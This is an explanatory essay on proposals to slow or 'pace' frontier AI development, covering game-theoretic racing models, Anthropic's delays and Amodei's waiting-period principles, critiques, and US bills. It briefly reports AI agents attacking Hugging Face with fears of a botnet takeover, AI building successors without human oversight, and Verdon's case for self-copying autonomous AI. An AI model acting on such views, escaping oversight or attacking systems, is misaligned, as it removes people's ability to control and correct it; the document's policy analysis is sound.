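Buterin and Verdon disagreed about slowing AI. Buterin favored reaching AGI a few years later, and not only because of the risk of catastrophe. He said that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people's individual circumstances, according to Coinlive, and he pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others sleep on the street. Verdon, who has long rejected slowing down, argued on Fridman's podcast that people cooperate more when there is growth to share and quarrel when there is less to divide. That may be true of stagnation, but AGI in eight years instead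 of four would still mean very fast growth by any historical standard.

Verdon and Buterin disagree most deeply about autonomous artificial life, which Buterin had argued about with Sigil Wen a month earlier. Verdon thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. He told Fridman that language models should have freedom of speech, and that people should listen when AI systems make good points about how to steer civilisation. An AI that earns its living and copies itself is an early example of the process that e/acc wants to accelerate. Buterin wants AI that makes people more capable and leaves them in charge. Physics can't settle this disagreement, because a person could accept all of Verdon's thermodynamics and still want humans to decide what happens next.

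## Can anyone slow AI development down?

Buterin doubts that humanity can choose a slower path to AGI. No single company can slow AI development. If Anthropic stopped training models, its rivals in America and China would continue, and Anthropic would lose money and influence without making its rivals' models any safer. In July 2026 Axios reported that leading American developers increasingly thought AI development might soon have to slow down, but that none believed it could slow down alone.

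### The racing game

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to describe the view they are arguing against (higher numbers are better, and only their order matters):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
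| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are wrong. They lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still never worse than holding back. Both choices earn 3 against a cautious rival, while against a racing rival, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. A developer worried that its rival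 will race would therefore still race.

Their last change, which matters more, is to raise the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5, because they expect cooperation to reduce the risk of both accidents and war. A should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. However, the 5 is an assumption about how well cooperation would go, and a developer who doubts it still has the original incentive not to hold back.

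Inspection can help even with the original payoffs. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each will start racing again as soon as inspectors catch the other cheating. A developer that cheats gets 2 if caught and 4 if not. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheating, it yields less on average than the 3 that an honest developer gets. A penalty of 1 for getting caught would lower that detection threshold to a third. Inspectors also have to catch a developer cheating before it gains a decisive lead.

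Inspecting AI development is partly feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that frontier training may keep needing large computer clusters, which are fairly easy to monitor. But better algorithms could make training easier to hide, and developers worry that inspectors would learn their secrets.

A developer's beliefs about risk matter too. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Suppose a catastrophe gives both developers −10, and can happen only if somebody races. A's average payoffs then depend on how likely A thinks it is:

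| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both hold back | A races alone | B races alone | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Race |
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 2.6 | −1 | −0.4 | Do the same as B |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 2.6 | −1 | −1.6 | Hold back |

In the bottom row, A should hold back even if B races, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs the benefit of racing. A developer that accepts the second row's assumptions will race, even though it considers the catastrophe just as bad. So one optimistic developer is enough to start a race, and stopping that developer would take inspections or penalties.

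### The fear that China would lead

The players may also be countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that whoever first controls AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. On this view, an authoritarian government might use that power to end free elections permanently. They quote Marc Andreessen's claim that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins "global AI dominance". President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

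Companies that want to slow down share this fear. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that they can shape its rules. This argument resembles the alignment-first one because both are about avoiding a mistake that nobody could undo, but the mistake here is a government that people can't remove rather than a machine that they can't control.

There is a similar argument for a careful company to stay in the race. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post, one commenter supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then double the risk by stopping alone. But this comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on other companies. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so without Anthropic the race might be slower and the chance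 of AI going well might be higher than 60%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the AI race would be worth as much as people suppose. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate another, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the model's weights, since AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. A nuclear power about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres. If AI began improving itself very quickly, one country could gain a huge lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

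In 2025, they also thought that neither the United States nor China was really racing towards AGI yet, and warned that an American sprint would persuade China to start one. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. It might gain some time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes.

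### Asking for brakes

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report, "When AI builds itself", disclosing that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. It did not pause its own development. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the report arguably more important than the company's public quarrel with the US government that month.

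In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

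Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By a rough count Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, with many senior people among them.

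Nate Soares thought the wording was far too mild. He compared the signatories to engineers who can't agree whether a bridge has a small chance of collapsing or a 90% chance, and who begin by announcing that it could greatly improve people's commutes. The authorities would close such a bridge. He also doubted that the statement's "security measures" could contain a self-improving superintelligence. His criticism is fair if the statement was meant to describe the danger. As a request for tools, the statement benefits from being acceptable to people with very different estimates of the danger. For the same reason, the signatures don't show how many signatories would use the tools.

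Fortune (2026) reported that any slowdown would depend on verifying it and on holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Competition law is another obstacle, because courts normally treat an agreement between rivals to produce less as a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust among the difficulties when he signed. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once, with outsiders to verify it, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

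People also disagreed about what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes innovation, examined the July statement and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but weaker evidence on how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. The institute called "pacing" a vague term and proposed a narrower meaning, in which experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that reached one of those thresholds would have reasons to move staff and computers to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

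In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what "pacing" meant, which let opponents of pacing attack plans its supporters had never proposed. He uses the word to mean choosing a speed and adjusting it as circumstances change, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The first reason has some outside support. METR later examined Anthropic's internal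 data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
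- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. This was a sensible place to start, because evaluators can act as the inspectors in the racing game and a company can admit them without slowing down. It therefore gives up little if its rivals refuse, but the evaluators can't stop a race until the rivals admit them too.

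Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, TechRadar reported, and Sam Altman also spoke in favour of slowing down. Trump rejected the idea because China would catch up. Chinese officials called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook".

### Fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could stop companies training or deploying models above certain capability levels if safety and security had not kept up.

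The waiting period is the most original of these. AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code, so a law against all recursive self-improvement would ban much harmless work. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could lengthen. The company's staff and evaluators could then examine the new model before it had any influence on the next one.

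Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

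The AI Futures Project estimated how much time each of these measures would gain. Lifland gives the figures for the training delay and the waits, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the one for a cap on computing power:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
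| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

The first three rows are medians, and the estimates for the waits are very uncertain. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. A six-week delay could achieve so little because Anthropic postponed one training run while the rest of its research continued, and much of that research will still be useful when the run begins.

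A wait, by contrast, slows every generation of models. Suppose each new model makes AI research one and a half times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken just over nine days with the new one, so they lose nearly five days. Over six generations, they lose four weeks. With a 75-day wait, they lose 25 days per generation, or about five months in all. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it produces similar results for the later milestone.

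Any real gain in alignment or security would be worth more than two or three days of training, so the short delay doesn't show that Anthropic wasted its time. But outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs, a question the embedded evaluators could answer.

Slowing down didn't appear to worry investors. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. A one-day price movement can have many causes, but this one doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish a company for a short delay.

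### Why six weeks may not be enough

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states develop advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious about a deal. The Americans would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, they would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. In the racing game, this means holding back first and watching what the other player does. A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the Americans would lose ground by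 pausing, and they could limit that loss if they found out quickly that China was still racing.

Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably unavoidable, because America's lead is far shorter than the many years he expects safety to take. Amodei's figures support this. He hopes for an extra year or two, but says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the democracies slowed down alone, they would use up their lead before gaining that extra time, unless they could also slow China. Amodei hopes export controls on advanced chips will slow China somewhat.

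The two also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei's last principle makes each step forward depend on enough progress on safety, but Lifland thinks the science of judging that progress is still poor. Larsen and Dean would instead cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, which is easier to measure. Companies would first publish how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the capped share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

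This has a commercial advantage over a pause, because the company can sell the computing power it no longer uses for research. But the company could relabel research as customer service, so auditors would have to check what the computers were doing as well as how many there were. Larsen and Dean don't expect the extra year to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use it to prepare stronger measures.

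### Who gains if the leaders slow down?

Critics suspect that pacing suits the companies that propose it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) allowed that the proposals might be sincere, but argued that leading developers would also benefit strategically from time to deal with the overhangs their rapid progress had created. In Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. A company with doubts about that race would like its competitors to slow down too.

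A related worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but all of it for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models does less to protect the leaders, because it slows them and lets smaller companies catch up. The risk of capture therefore depends on the details of the law, and a self-interested company can still propose a good law.

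Some of Amodei's positions would be expensive for Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want obeying a safety law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both positions. He is less convinced by what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and its good practices spread to rivals who want the same staff and customers. He thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate, and that a company racing to set an example also makes the others race towards superintelligence.

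Other opponents object to slowing down at all. Ravi Kumar S (2026) argued against it in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in TIME about two weeks after Amodei's September essay. The Institute for Progress wants the government to prepare for pacing, but also warns that slowing frontier development could slow growth and delay cures.

How much those losses matter depends on how they are measured. If AI would have prevented every death in the meantime, a delay of two and a half days would mean about 425,000 more deaths. It would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about one in 19,000. A five-month delay would have to cut that risk by about 0.3 percentage points. These are upper limits, since no early system will prevent every death. A waiting period restricts only a new model's use in AI research, so biologists can still use the model at once, but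 they get the next model later than they otherwise would.

China has its own reasons for suspicion. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps restricting its supply of advanced chips, and he describes a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a request to stay behind. In the racing game, both players get the same payoff if they hold back together, but a deal that preserved an American lead would give China a smaller payoff and more reason to cheat. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier Amodei proposal, similarly doubted that other countries would cooperate with rules that rich democracies had designed without them.

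In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that he has grown sceptical of the whole debate because it depends on whether recursive self-improvement is near. If AI could do great harm without improving itself, limiting self-improvement would address only part of the danger. Such a limit would still give defenders more time before each new capability arrived.

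### Going slower to get there sooner

Someone who wants AI as soon as possible might still support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarizes this as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying about soldiers who hurry and then have to correct their mistakes.

The Institute for Progress expects that if automated research causes serious harm, the public will demand action and politicians may respond with crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Something similar happened to Cruise's driverless taxis. An accelerationist should fear a ban on new data centres more than a 60-day wait.

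Suppose that at full speed, developers have an accident after every three years of work on average, and governments respond each time by stopping all AI research for two years. Over the long run, the developers make 60% of the progress they would have made uninterrupted. If they work at 80% of full speed and have such an accident only every 20 years, they make 73%, so the slower developers get further. But if accidents at full speed happened only every ten years, developers working at full speed would make 83%, and the accelerationist should choose full speed.

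So the argument depends on how much safer a slower pace would be and how harshly governments would react. It also gives accelerationists a reason to prefer modest limits now, while the companies can help design them, over laws that a frightened legislature might pass in haste. It can't persuade someone like Guillaume Verdon, who thinks central control of AI is the main danger. It also assumes that the accidents are small enough for research to resume afterwards.

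### What the law could do

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law. The publication Transformer compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed the much more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

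| Proposal | Speed | Direction | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No direct limit | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | No direct limit | A regulator and evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The government could block dangerous models |
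| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in advanced AI development | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | Nobody could lawfully release a banned system |
| Amodei's five principles | A wait before new models improve later ones, and limits on training | Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Mandatory testing, and power to block a release |

The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. These steps would influence the direction of AI development, because they affect who can find a fault and have it corrected, but they would not by themselves slow anyone down.

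A law that regulates only the release of models would not address much of what worries the July signatories. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Schiff's requirement for approval before release could still protect the public from a dangerous product, and it might slow development if companies had to wait longer for revenue.

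The SAFE AI Act would reach further, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in the summer of 2028. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated their AI research by 2028, so the Act's limits on speed might start after the acceleration they are meant to control.

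The Sanders-Casar ban would affect both the speed and direction of AI development, and the main objection to it is its wide scope. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the ban's list of precursor traits would make some of today's AI illegal. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban is closer to Amodei's waiting period, though the waiting period would eventually let companies use a new model for AI research.

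President Trump is the largest obstacle to all of these in the United States, since Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. His position has moved a little. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Testing and evaluators might count as guardrails, but a legal limit on the speed of development would be much harder to reconcile with either remark.

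The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress wants to use these talks to prepare verification methods, and proposes building a data centre whose work inspectors could check completely. Neither the hotline nor the data centre would slow AI down now, but both governments would need such tools before they could trust an agreement.

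The Trump administration has shown that a government can act quickly without a new law. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Fortune reported that Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks. The order restricted who could use the models, and officials gave little public explanation for it. A deliberate slowdown would need clearer rules, and they would have to apply to rivals too.
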